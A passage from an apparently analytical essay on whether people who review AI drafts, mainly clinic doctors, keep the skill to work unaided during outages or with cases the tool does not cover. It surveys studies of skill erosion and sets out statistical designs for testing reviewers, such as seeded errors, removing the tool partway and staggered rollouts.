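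The results may differ because the assistants left people with different amounts of work. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants could get a complete answer free. In the logic-puzzle study, each request revealed one position out of six, at a price. The Othello players had to make their first move before the assistant appeared, then send it at least five messages. Those who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages later beat the results of players who had never had help by 1.78 discs per game, although again they had not been assigned to do so. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, an AI draft resembles the arrangement that did the most harm, because it arrives complete and free. But unlike the people doing fractions, a reviewer has to check the draft and answer for it.

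#### What a short session can show

Liu and colleagues' experiments each took about 15 minutes and the logic-puzzle study took about an hour. Both teams tested people immediately after the help ended. People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop must come from something faster than skill loss, such as less practice that day or less willingness to try. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the first hour of an outage than to two years of reviewing. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether daily use would increase or reduce it.

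*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, eleven quarters of activity on a commercial learning platform, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. But those students were still building the skill, so the result is better evidence of never-skilling than of what a doctor with fifteen years of practice would lose.

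### The accountants who lost their software

The best-documented case of people losing a tool after years of use comes from a Finnish firm that keeps accounts for other companies. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) call it AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. Part of its work is depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine or a building over the years a company uses it. In Finland, the depreciation a company records in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Uncorrected differences build up over the years and become hard to trace.

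Accountants at AccComp entered the details of each asset into a program, which calculated the figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm simplified its IT by replacing the program with a general accounting system that did much less. The accountants had relied on the program for seven years by one account and more than ten by another. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they now struggled to do the work without it.

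*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that when the firm was planning the new system, the accountants could not list all the features they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The firm decided to do without a feature that people had described as a "luxury", which turned out to be the step that allocated depreciation differences to the assets. Nobody did this step for up to two years, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheet figures did not match.

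This was a failure of framing. The accountants might have managed to allocate the differences with a textbook and some patience if someone had asked them to, but nobody knew the job existed. An unaided doctor can make the same kind of mistake by never thinking of the question that matters, even if she competently handles every question she does think of.

One of the accountants had done the work by hand before the program arrived but had since lost the skill, and another had started with the program and never learned to work without it. They recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and writing manuals for each other. They also copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their calculations against the program's past results. For the hardest cases, the firm paid the program's maker for advice.

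The organisational version of the substitution claim held up in the end, but only because another company still had the original skill. It also helped that the work could wait, since an accountant can correct depreciation a year late. That delay wouldn't be possible in urgent work such as treating a stroke.

One could fairly object that these accountants were not really reviewers, since they trusted the program and rarely opened the help pages that explained its reasoning. More careful checking might well have kept some of the skill alive. But the program was reliable, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports, so the accountants had little reason to check. Reviewers of an AI system that rarely fails would be in much the same position.

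The evidence is also limited because it comes from one firm and relies on people's memories, and only three of those interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right that the firm gained overall. The software saved work for years, and the papers don't compare those savings with the harm the disruption caused.

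### Outages, suspensions and half-finished work

AccComp chose when to switch its program off, but an outage can come halfway through a morning, with notes finished for some patients and interviews interrupted for others. The doctor then has to decide which patients can't wait, and she has to continue cases she did not start, much like Bainbridge's operators.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,174 adults in Argentina could explain a case they had just worked on, with or without AI. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a café, along with a report that contained text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and about half of them could use an AI assistant. Then, without the assistant, all participants had to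 tell the boss, who had not yet read their reply, what the root cause was, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the case.

People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than people who had worked alone. Among participants with less education, those with access to the AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. This favours the substitution claim, since it suggests that people can understand and explain a case they did not solve alone, though the assistant might already have told them the answer. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the result learning, because participants did not have to solve a new problem.

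Among participants who had asked for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task than the typical participant scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the questions afterwards than those who hurried, though both groups sent equally good replies to the boss. Participants chose their own pace, so the extra time may not be the cause. Still, a doctor who has read this morning's transcripts closely can probably pick those cases up again, while one who has skimmed them may have to start over.

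Hospital staff already go back to paper when their electronic records systems fail. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime*, examined 76 reports of safety incidents during such failures. About half concerned laboratory tests. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed the backup procedure or there wasn't one. Because the reports cover only incidents, they can't show how often a hospital copes. But the doctors in those hospitals had never stopped making diagnoses, and losing their records and usual ways of passing on information was enough to cause trouble. An outage in our clinic would take away the interviews and draft diagnoses too.

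#### Waiting for the tool to come back

If an outage is short, the simplest response is to wait. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The participants postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted a lower standard in their reading and writing. They also underestimated how long tasks would take. After the study ended, one said she ought to start on the tasks she had postponed.

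Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps show how people had adapted their work to the tool, not that they had lost skill. This seems right for most of what the diaries describe. Someone who expects a tool back on Friday can sensibly leave a tedious job until then. But waiting may have been the only option for the developer who described himself as unable to catch a bug, and for a student who said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

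Participants also saw some benefits in the four days. They felt they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves. Some asked other people for help, which they had been avoiding, and two found it more useful than asking a language model. These are ten people's impressions, and nobody measured the quality of their work.

Waiting is a poor plan if nobody knows when the tool will return. A fault may last an afternoon, like the one at the internet company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025. But a supplier can also suspend a customer's account or pause a model because of a safety concern, and a regulator can order a service to stop. A clinic that postpones its less urgent patients on the first day of a suspension may have to see them unaided a month later, along with new patients.

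Italy's data-protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which tested how well people worked without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output among Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This is reassuring about short interruptions, but ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so those programmers had learned to work without it and had little time to forget how. A ban today would also affect people who have never worked without it.

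### Cases that give no warning

A doctor usually has more time for a case the tool doesn't cover than for one interrupted by an outage. On Wednesday the rest of the clinic is working normally, so she can phone a paediatrician about the baby with a fever while the system interviews everyone else. She also starts the case herself, so she doesn't have to reconstruct what the system had been doing.

Practice on the usual cases may mislead her. An adult with a fever who looks well probably is well, but a nine-week-old with a fever who looks well can have a serious infection. El Tarhouny and Farghaly expect clinicians who always work with prompts and ready-made frameworks to become good at matching patients to familiar patterns and to struggle when a patient doesn't fit one. Their paper is an opinion piece and offers no measurements of this. It agrees with Elstein and colleagues' finding that skill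 at one kind of case poorly predicts skill at another, but that finding would apply to any doctor, so one experienced with adults who had never reviewed an AI draft might do no better with the baby.

With children, the doctor at least knows from the clinic's rule that she is on her own. Many other limits are harder to write down. Suppose a 50-year-old man with a transplanted heart says that he gets tired easily. He is an adult, so the system is allowed to interview him, although its makers may have tested it on few patients like him or none. The draft lists his lack of chest pain as a reassuring sign. But surgeons cut the nerves to the heart during a transplant, so a recipient can have a dangerously poor blood supply to the heart and feel no pain.

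On Tuesday the doctor knows she has to think for herself because the screen is blank. Here the screen shows a tidy note, and she will call a specialist only if she realises that the absence of pain means something different in a transplant patient. To recognise that a case is outside the system's limits, she has to work out what kind of case it is, which is a large part of framing it.

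## How an institution could test the substitution

The clinic has two years of data on its doctors, covering every approval and edit they made and how many of the final diagnoses were right. These data don't show whether the doctors could still make diagnoses unaided.

### What the clinic's own figures leave out

An approval shows only that somebody clicked a button. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Both would appear in the log as human decisions.

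Even a log full of review activity is weak evidence that the review was effective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even though they were actively working and felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

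An override rate alone doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 notes, of which 50 are wrong, and two doctors each review all of them. The first doctor overrides 45 of the wrong notes and 5 correct ones. The second overrides 5 of the wrong notes and 45 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second has missed nine times as many errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading some of the cases behind it. The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log why reviewers overrode the AI. Those logs would help to tell the two doctors apart, but they would not include the errors that the doctors missed.

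A person's accuracy while using the tool depends on both their own skill and the tool's performance. In a study of logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues used people's scores while help was available to predict how well they would do alone immediately afterwards. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had used the help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. These errors are small next to average scores of between three and four, but they go in opposite directions, so a manager who ranked staff by their assisted results would favour the people who relied on the tool most.

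A useful test needs comparable cases and a comparison group, so the clinic cannot just set an exam without AI and compare the marks with everyday results. Fan made a similar comparison using public data on 181 university students, who scored well above their supervised exam results on assignments where they could use AI. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

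### Three stations

Several writers have proposed parts of such a test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation of human oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, their mental load and whether the work recovers. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests planting controlled AI errors in one trial condition and temporarily removing the tool in another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats handing work over to a person and detecting the AI's errors as separate achievements, which is a good reason to test them separately. The design below combines these ideas, with one station for each way the tool can fail.

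| Station | Failure it imitates | What the participant receives | What the examiners score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Silent error | Finished drafts with their source material, some containing planted errors, while the tool runs normally | Errors found, sound drafts wrongly rejected, quality of the repairs |
| Removal partway | Outage | A case that the tool has begun, then a blank screen | What the participant rechecks, what she still asks, the result |
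| Cold start | Uncovered case, or a new case during an outage | Raw material only, such as a patient actor, a client's papers or a bug report | Framing and result, as separate scores |

Practised reviewers, like our doctor, take the test alongside practised doers, who had similar experience when the tool arrived but have kept working without it. The strongest version of the substitution claim is about this comparison. If the clinic tested only its reviewers and they solved 70% of the cases, it wouldn't know whether the cases were hard or the reviewers had lost skill.

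Everyone works on new cases, since otherwise the test might measure memory. Independent experts agree on the correct answers beforehand and mark the results without knowing who belongs to which group. They should not rely on the AI system to decide the correct answers. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both depend on the same incorrect reference material, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

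The clinic also has to decide what else participants may use during the test. Trattner (2026) calls this the access regime in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, and notes that a closed-book test and a test with ordinary sources measure different abilities. Our doctor would still have her textbooks and a telephone during an outage, so the test should allow both but exclude a general chatbot, which would do much of what the missing system did.

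#### Planting errors

A *seeded error* is a known error that someone plants in otherwise verified work to see whether reviewers find it. Airports have used a similar method for years, with X-ray machines that occasionally project a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this lets airports measure screeners' performance and gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

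When threats are rare, screeners become less inclined to report one and miss more of them. If half the drafts in the clinic's test contain errors, the doctors will probably be more suspicious than on an ordinary day, and the test will overstate how well they usually catch errors. But if only 5% contain errors, the clinic needs 2,000 drafts to include 100 faulty ones. A large organisation could spread those over several months, while a small one may have to use a higher proportion of faulty drafts and treat the result as an upper estimate.

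The planted errors should include omissions and wrongly framed problems as well as false statements. Monday's note would be a good one, because its only visible fault is a missing question. Some participants, chosen at random, should get the same cases without a draft. If people usually think of angina without a draft but miss it when the draft gives "acid reflux" as the diagnosis, they have the knowledge but are deferring to the tool, so more cardiology lessons would do little to help them.

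Reviewers may well do better than doers at this station, because they know how the tool tends to behave. That would be a fair result and would count in favour of review competence, but it would not show how reviewers would do at the other two stations.

#### Taking the tool away

At the second station, the system interviews a patient actor and stops after about half its questions. Participants should not know in which cases it will stop.

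*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) calls the assumption under test "fallback-performance equivalence". It holds if people who reject the AI's work and take over are as likely to produce a correct result as whoever did the work before would have been unaided. The paper says that we cannot presume this about a person who judges AI output, because she has already seen the AI's material. An AI's half-finished interview might save her ten minutes, or it might have asked only about digestion and left her thinking about the stomach.

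To find out which, the clinic could have the system start half of these cases well and half badly, and have some participants work through the same cases from the beginning. If people do worse after a bad start than with no start, the clinic might tell its doctors to start over after an interruption.

#### Starting from nothing

In the cold start, a patient actor walks in and says she feels dizzy. Examiners score the doctor's framing of the problem separately from the result because either can be good without the other. A doctor who sends every dizzy patient to hospital will never send home a patient who is having a stroke, but she hasn't shown she can diagnose one. Another may ask the right questions in a sensible order and then choose the wrong tablet.

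Before the test, the experts can list the facts that a competent doctor would find out, the dangerous explanations she would consider and the point at which she would know enough to act. It is better to score a recording of the test and afterwards ask the doctor being tested which explanations she had in mind, because interrupting her after five minutes to ask may prompt her to think of more.

This station needs both familiar and unfamiliar cases, scored separately, because a doctor might manage the dizzy woman but not the feverish baby. To test the more modest version of the substitution claim, examiners should also record whether each patient reached safety, even if the diagnosis was wrong or missing.

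#### Time and confidence

At every station, the clinic should record how long people take, since slowness matters in an outage, and how sure they are.

Confidence matters because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask for help. Trattner recommends asking people for the probability that their answer is correct, rather than using a slider from "guessing" to "certain", which doesn't produce a probability. The examiners can then square the difference between that probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a doctor who is wrong scores 0.81 if she was 90% sure and 0.36 if she was 60% sure. The average over many cases is the *Brier score*. It also depends on how often people are right, so the clinic should report accuracy beside it.

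The order of the stations should also vary at random. In a study that Trattner describes, people checked health claims with and without an AI assistant. Without the assistant, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. But everyone did the assisted claims first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the difference, and Trattner does not treat it as a measure of the assistant's effect alone.

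### Telling skill from suspicion

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft, so to score her fairly, the examiners also have to count what she does with sound drafts. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the same problem for airport screeners, who can be right or wrong about both dangerous and harmless bags. Rejecting a faulty draft is a *hit*, and rejecting a sound one is a *false alarm*.

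*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, so z(5%) is −1.645, z(50%) is 0, and z(90%) is about 1.28. If a reviewer rejects faulty and sound drafts equally often, the two terms are equal and d′ is 0, which means she can't tell faulty drafts from sound ones.

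*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes d′, how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, from the *criterion*, where the reviewer draws the line between them. A single accuracy score can't show which of the two has changed.

Gan and Gan describe an imaginary organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors. Without the checker, the staff find 50.0% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound work, so d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. The table gives their other figures.

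| Situation | Errors found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 |
| The same staff without the checker, but more suspicious | 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 |
| A target of 90% without the checker | 90.0% | 5% | 2.926 |

In the second row, the staff have become more suspicious. They find 79% of errors instead of 50%, but they also reject four times as much sound work and are no better at telling errors from sound work. The extra suspicion might be sensible during an outage, but an organisation that counted only the errors found, and not the false alarms, would think its staff had become much more skilled.

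The staff are slightly above the target with the checker but far below it without the checker, at 1.645 against 2.926. Their performance on a normal day would not have revealed this shortfall.

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would estimate a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.1. That is precise enough to conclude that the staff miss the target, but not to detect a gradual loss of skill, because one period's loss in the same example would lower d′ only to about 1.53.

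At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 sound cases produce about five false alarms, so one more or fewer noticeably changes the estimate of d′. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error of d′ to 0.16. Comparing two groups requires more data. If each group's d′ has a standard error of 0.25, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35, so reviewers and doers would have to differ by roughly 0.7 for a conventional test to find the difference statistically significant.

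Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker by itself on cases from current work. If its d′ has fallen since the last test, it may have begun to fail silently, perhaps because the work has changed. The clinic's system writes drafts instead of flagging errors, so the clinic could have experts count how many recent drafts are faulty.

A high d′ is good evidence that someone can find errors of the planted kinds in existing work. It can't replace the cold start, because a doctor who scores well at the first station might still not know what to ask the dizzy woman when there is no draft to review.

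### What removing the tool measures

Suppose the clinic's doctors diagnose 90% of test cases correctly with the system and 70% without it. The 20-point gap doesn't show that they have lost skill, because they may have scored 70%, or even 60%, before the system arrived.

Trattner, who studies tools that help people judge whether online claims are true, distinguishes the two quantities confused in this mistake. The *Tool-Removal Cost* is the immediate difference in performance with and without the tool, for people with the same history. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* is the delayed effect of past practice. To measure this delayed effect, researchers assign people to practise in different ways, wait, and then test everyone on new cases without the tool.

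In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly without it, as do people who practised unaided. People who had no extra practice get 60%. Removing the tool immediately lowers the first group's accuracy by 20 points, even though practising with AI left them as capable as unaided practice would have. When the comparison is with unaided practice, Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan", because the extra accuracy disappears with the tool.

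The drop in doctors' scores when the tool is removed also depends on the tool. If the supplier improves the system and the doctors now score 95% with it, the drop grows from 20 points to 25, even though their unaided skill hasn't changed. A small drop could mean that the doctors are excellent alone, or that they and the system are equally poor, so it isn't reassuring in itself.

The strongest version of the substitution claim depends on how reviewing AI output affects people's later unaided skill, compared with people who kept doing the work. A clinic that wants to know whether its doctors have lost skill also needs their scores on comparable cases from before the tool arrived, because a gap between the two groups could arise if those who kept doing the work improved.

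Trattner suggests waiting one or two weeks before the delayed test, and adding later tests to study long-term use. The wait keeps out of the result short-lived effects such as the unwillingness to persist that Liu and colleagues found minutes after removing an assistant. A clinic worried about outages should also test on the first day without the tool, because during an outage it will see patients before any such effect has worn off.

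### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

If 20 reviewers and 20 doers each took on one cold-start case, and 14 reviewers (70%) and 16 doers (80%) reached the correct result, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. That wouldn't show that the reviewers are as good as the doers. The 95% confidence interval would run from the reviewers being about 37 percentage points worse to 17 points better, so the test could easily have missed a serious loss of accuracy. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a real difference, so a clinic that wants reassurance has an incentive to test few people.

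The same problem arises in larger studies. In the study of health claims, 552 American adults practised in one of three ways, and 474 of them returned about eight days later to judge new claims without AI. Trattner compared people who had seen the AI's answer first with people who had seen evidence and committed to a judgment before seeing the answer. The difference was not quite significant. He had also set a limit of five percentage points in either direction for calling the groups equivalent, but the data couldn't establish equivalence either. He concluded that the question remained open.

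To support the substitution claim, the clinic first has to decide how much worse reviewers could be before it would matter, which is the *non-inferiority margin*. Then it tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the reviewers pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for their score minus the doers' score lies above −10. They could therefore pass with a slightly lower score than the doers.

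The clinic must choose the margin before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the reviewers can meet. The margin should depend more on the consequences of mistakes than on statistics. Ten points might be tolerable for routine dizziness but far too generous for deciding whether to send a feverish baby home, so the clinic may need a separate, stricter limit for dangerous mistakes. It should also set a minimum score for both groups, because matching the doers doesn't make reviewers safe to rely on if the doers solve only half the cases.

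#### How many people it takes

The following numbers are planning arithmetic and do not come from a study. Suppose doers get 80% of cases right, reviewers are truly just as good, and the margin is 10 points. The clinic accepts a 2.5% chance of passing reviewers who are really 10 points worse (a one-sided test), and wants an 80% chance of passing reviewers who deserve it (the test's power). These choices correspond to bell-curve values of 1.96 and 0.84. The number of case readings in each group is

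*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.10² ≈ 251.

A case reading here means one person working through one case. The clinic learns less from ten readings by one doctor than from single readings by ten doctors, because a good doctor tends to do well on all of them. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's results are. If it is 0.1 and each person takes ten cases, the clinic needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many readings as it would if all the results were independent. That raises the requirement from about 25 people per group to about 48, who would provide about 477 readings.

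To have 48 people per group at the final test, the clinic should recruit 60 per group if it expects a fifth to drop out. If the reviewers are truly two points worse than the doers, a gap the clinic would accept, it needs nearly 80 per group at the final test to have the same chance of passing them. Halving the margin from ten points to five raises the original 48 to about 190.

Most clinics don't have 96 doctors, let alone 48 who have kept working unaided. They could run the test jointly with other clinics or accept a weaker conclusion. With a margin of 20 points, 12 people per group would be enough, but a pass would then mean only that the reviewers are less than 20 points worse than the doctors who work unaided.

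The test also needs enough different cases. If everyone gets the same ten, the result may reflect those ten more than general medical skill, particularly since skill at one kind of case is a poor guide to skill at another. Trattner notes that extra answers can't fully make up for having too few distinct items. The clinic would do better to give each person a different ten from a pool of perhaps a hundred cases.

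### Introducing the tool in stages

Even a careful comparison of people who review AI output with people who work unaided can mislead if they chose their own group. Doctors who refused the tool, for example, may have been more confident to begin with. Comparing the same doctors before and after the tool arrived avoids that problem but has others, as the Polish colonoscopy study illustrates.

That study covered only the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the date of the examination determined whether later procedures used AI. This makes it less likely that doctors reserved AI for higher-risk patients, but it doesn't remove other differences between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani notes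 that the workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 after AI was introduced. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience would lose skill in three months.

Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout, which statisticians call a *stepped-wedge design*. Every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. Suppose a company has 40 clinics and gives the tool to ten more of them, chosen at random, every six months. All the doctors take the unaided test before the first ten clinics get the tool and every six months after that. At the six-month test, doctors at ten clinics have been reviewing AI drafts for half a year, while doctors at the other 30 are still working unaided.

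If a bad flu season exhausts staff, scores will fall in all 40 clinics. The tool's effect is the additional fall in the ten that have it. Repeating the comparison at 12 and 18 months, with more clinics in the tool group each time, shows whether the gap grows. The analysis has to adjust for calendar date, because other conditions also change over the months in which more clinics get the tool.

The design works less well if the tool also changes the workload. If doctors no longer conduct interviews, a clinic may book twice as many patients, and the doctors may then do badly in the test because they are tired. The clinic should record how many patients each doctor sees and hold the tests in protected time, when doctors are rested. If the gap disappears under those conditions, the doctors probably still have the skill but are too busy to use it properly.

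Doctors who work at several clinics can also make the comparison less clear, so neighbouring clinics that share staff should switch together. To test whether practice prevents a decline, the company could randomly choose which clinics get extra training and then measure what the doctors learned, since equal hours of training may not produce equal skill.

This rollout allows a comparison with unaided doctors for only 18 months, because the last ten clinics then get the tool. After that, the company can still compare clinics that have used the tool for different lengths of time, but it will have no unaided group to compare with doctors who have been reviewing for two years. It could keep a few clinics waiting longer, but that would delay whatever benefits the tool brings.

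Waiting for a real outage is not a good substitute for a planned test. Gan and Gan point out that one event, such as a change in the system, may cause both the outage and unusually difficult work, so poor results during an outage don't prove that people have lost skill.

An institution that has already given everyone the tool can't stagger the rollout, but it could randomly assign some reviewers to work unaided for six months, under supervision if necessary, and then compare them with those who kept reviewing. This would show whether working unaided leaves people more capable than reviewing AI output does, but not how much skill they had already lost.

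### What could spoil the result

A doctor who knows that the cold start is on Friday can spend Thursday evening reading about dizziness. The test will then show what she can do with a day's notice, but outages come without notice. The clinic can tell its staff that there will be tests but not when. It can also lower the stakes. Fan, who proposes a similar programme for students, wants researchers, rather than the teachers who award grades, to control the measurements. If a doctor can't lose her job over the results, she has less reason to rehearse, though perhaps also less reason to try hard.

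Frequent testing can skew the results, because each test is also practice at working unaided. Doctors who are tested every month may keep a skill that others lose. That is good for them and their patients, but it would make reviewing look safer than it is in clinics that never test anyone. Trattner's solution to a similar problem in his own design is to leave a randomly chosen group out of the earlier tests and compare it with the rest at the end.

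Planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant, as Gan and Gan acknowledge. A wrong dose is easy to think of and insert, but a plausible note that solves the wrong problem is much harder to invent. The clinic can improve the test by copying real failures from complaints, corrected diagnoses and other clinics' incident reports. It can also report a separate score for each kind of error, because a group that averages 85% could be finding every wrong dose but hardly any missing questions.

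Departures can also bias the results. Suppose the clinic starts with 100 reviewers and tests the 75 who are still there two years later. If those who felt themselves getting rusty were the most likely to leave, reviewing will look less harmful than it is. If the best doctors left for jobs where they could practise fully, it will look more harmful. Trattner advises reporting how many people each group lost and how the leavers had scored at the start, though he warns that similar starting scores don't prove that the leavers would have ended up like the others. To prepare for next week's outage, the clinic needs to know about the people who still work there, but to judge whether reviewing preserves skill, it also needs to account for those who left.

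The most serious risk is to patients and clients. Trattner says that researchers should not withhold a tool during real, high-stakes decisions if people would ordinarily be entitled to use it, and recommends simulations, past cases and other low-risk exercises. Planted errors also need care, because a false dose in a real patient's note could reach the pharmacy, whereas the airport's picture of a gun is harmless because there is no gun in the bag. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. In a clinic, the safest way to do this is probably to slip closed cases into the review queue and have the software block anything a doctor signs on them.

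In a simulation, some people will be more careful than usual because examiners are watching, and others less careful because they know the patient is an actor who can't die. Both groups being compared face the same conditions, so this should distort the comparison less than the scores themselves.

### What each result would justify

With a 10-point margin, reviewers pass a station if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −10 and fail if the whole interval lies below −10. If the interval includes −10, the result is unresolved. The clinic's contingency plan should depend on the pattern of results across stations.

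| Pattern of results | What the institution may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers pass all three stations, on familiar and unfamiliar cases, and both groups meet the minimum standard | Reviewers can stand in for doers on the kinds of case tested | That this will last, or that it holds for people who never did the work unaided |
| Reviewers pass on seeded errors but fail the cold start | They are competent reviewers and need someone else to take over when there is no draft | That their good d′ makes up for the failure |
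| Reviewers pass the cold start on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones | They can see new patients of the usual kind during an outage | That they can handle cases outside the tool's limits |
| Reviewers pass the cold start but fail when the tool stops partway | They have kept the skill, but half-finished AI work confuses or misleads them | That they need retraining in the whole job |
| Reviewers fail on results but reliably get patients to safety and know when they are unsure | The modest version of the claim holds, if somebody can receive those patients | That they can replace doers |
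| Accuracy drops sharply without the tool, but reviewers still match doers | The tool is useful | That the reviewers have lost skill |
| Reviewers fail the cold start, and nobody has their earlier scores | The strongest version of the claim is false for this group | That they once had the skill and lost it |
| In a staggered rollout, unaided scores fall further in teams with the tool than in teams still waiting, with similar workloads | Switching to the tool probably caused a loss of unaided skill | That all teams or all kinds of case are equally affected |
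| The difference is not significant, but the interval includes −10 | Nothing yet, so the contingency plan should not count on reviewers as replacements | That reviewers and doers are equally good |
| Reviewers match doers, but both fall below the minimum standard | Neither group is a safe fallback for these cases | That the reviewers have passed |

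## What an institution can do if reviewers fail the test

Suppose the clinic's reviewers find planted errors as well as anyone but fail the cold start. Before it chooses a remedy, the clinic has to decide which skills it can do without. Retraining all the reviewers would take doctors away from patients, which isn't justified for a skill that nobody will need again.

### Which skills can go

Doctors have given up skills before without disaster. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to open it, because the technology lets them handle many of those complications in other ways.

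This is one surgeon's recollection, and "many" does not mean all. It is still a good argument, but for a narrower conclusion than it first suggests. Surgeons could give up open surgery because better instruments gradually replaced it as a fallback. Meanwhile, hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could open an abdomen. The younger ones also kept operating, so they still had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Our doctor has handed over much of that work, and there is no better fallback yet.

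TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes guidance from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society that aims "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems and that AI will do the same for doctors. They cite trainee radiologists who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used an AI tool. That benefits patients, but it doesn't show how well the trainees could score the disease without the tool.

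Even Oettl and colleagues, who welcome the change, write that doctors who manage AI systems will need deep medical knowledge as well as an understanding of how the models fail. This is the main reply to Chehade. A clinic can send for a surgeon to open an abdomen, but its own doctor has to suspect an error in a draft before the clinic can send for help with it. On Monday, when the draft said "acid reflux", nobody called for help because nobody knew that anything was wrong.

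TechTarget also reports a more radical view from the medical journal JAMA, that AI alone will probably give better care on cognitive tasks than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. Two of the article's authors run or invest in health technology companies. If they are right, a weak reviewer may do harm by overruling good drafts, and the clinic could stop reviewing some of them. It would still need someone who can work without AI when the system is down or when it doesn't cover a patient, such as a baby.

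The cases so far suggest four questions about a skill: how bad the harm would be if nobody had it, how much time there would be to act, who or what else could do the job, and how long relearning it would take. The answers have to be considered together. For example, a clinic can let a skill go if it could get help or relearn the skill before the harm occurred. The entries below are judgements about particular examples.

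| Skill | Harm if nobody has it | Time to act | Other fallback | Time to relearn | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a referral letter in the standard format | A short delay | Days | Any colleague | Hours | Let it go |
| Allocating depreciation differences, as the Finnish accountants once did | Wrong accounts | Months | The software's maker | Weeks or months | Let it go, but keep a list of the steps |
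| Opening the abdomen when keyhole surgery goes wrong | Death | Minutes | A colleague in the building | Years | Keep it in a few people on every shift |
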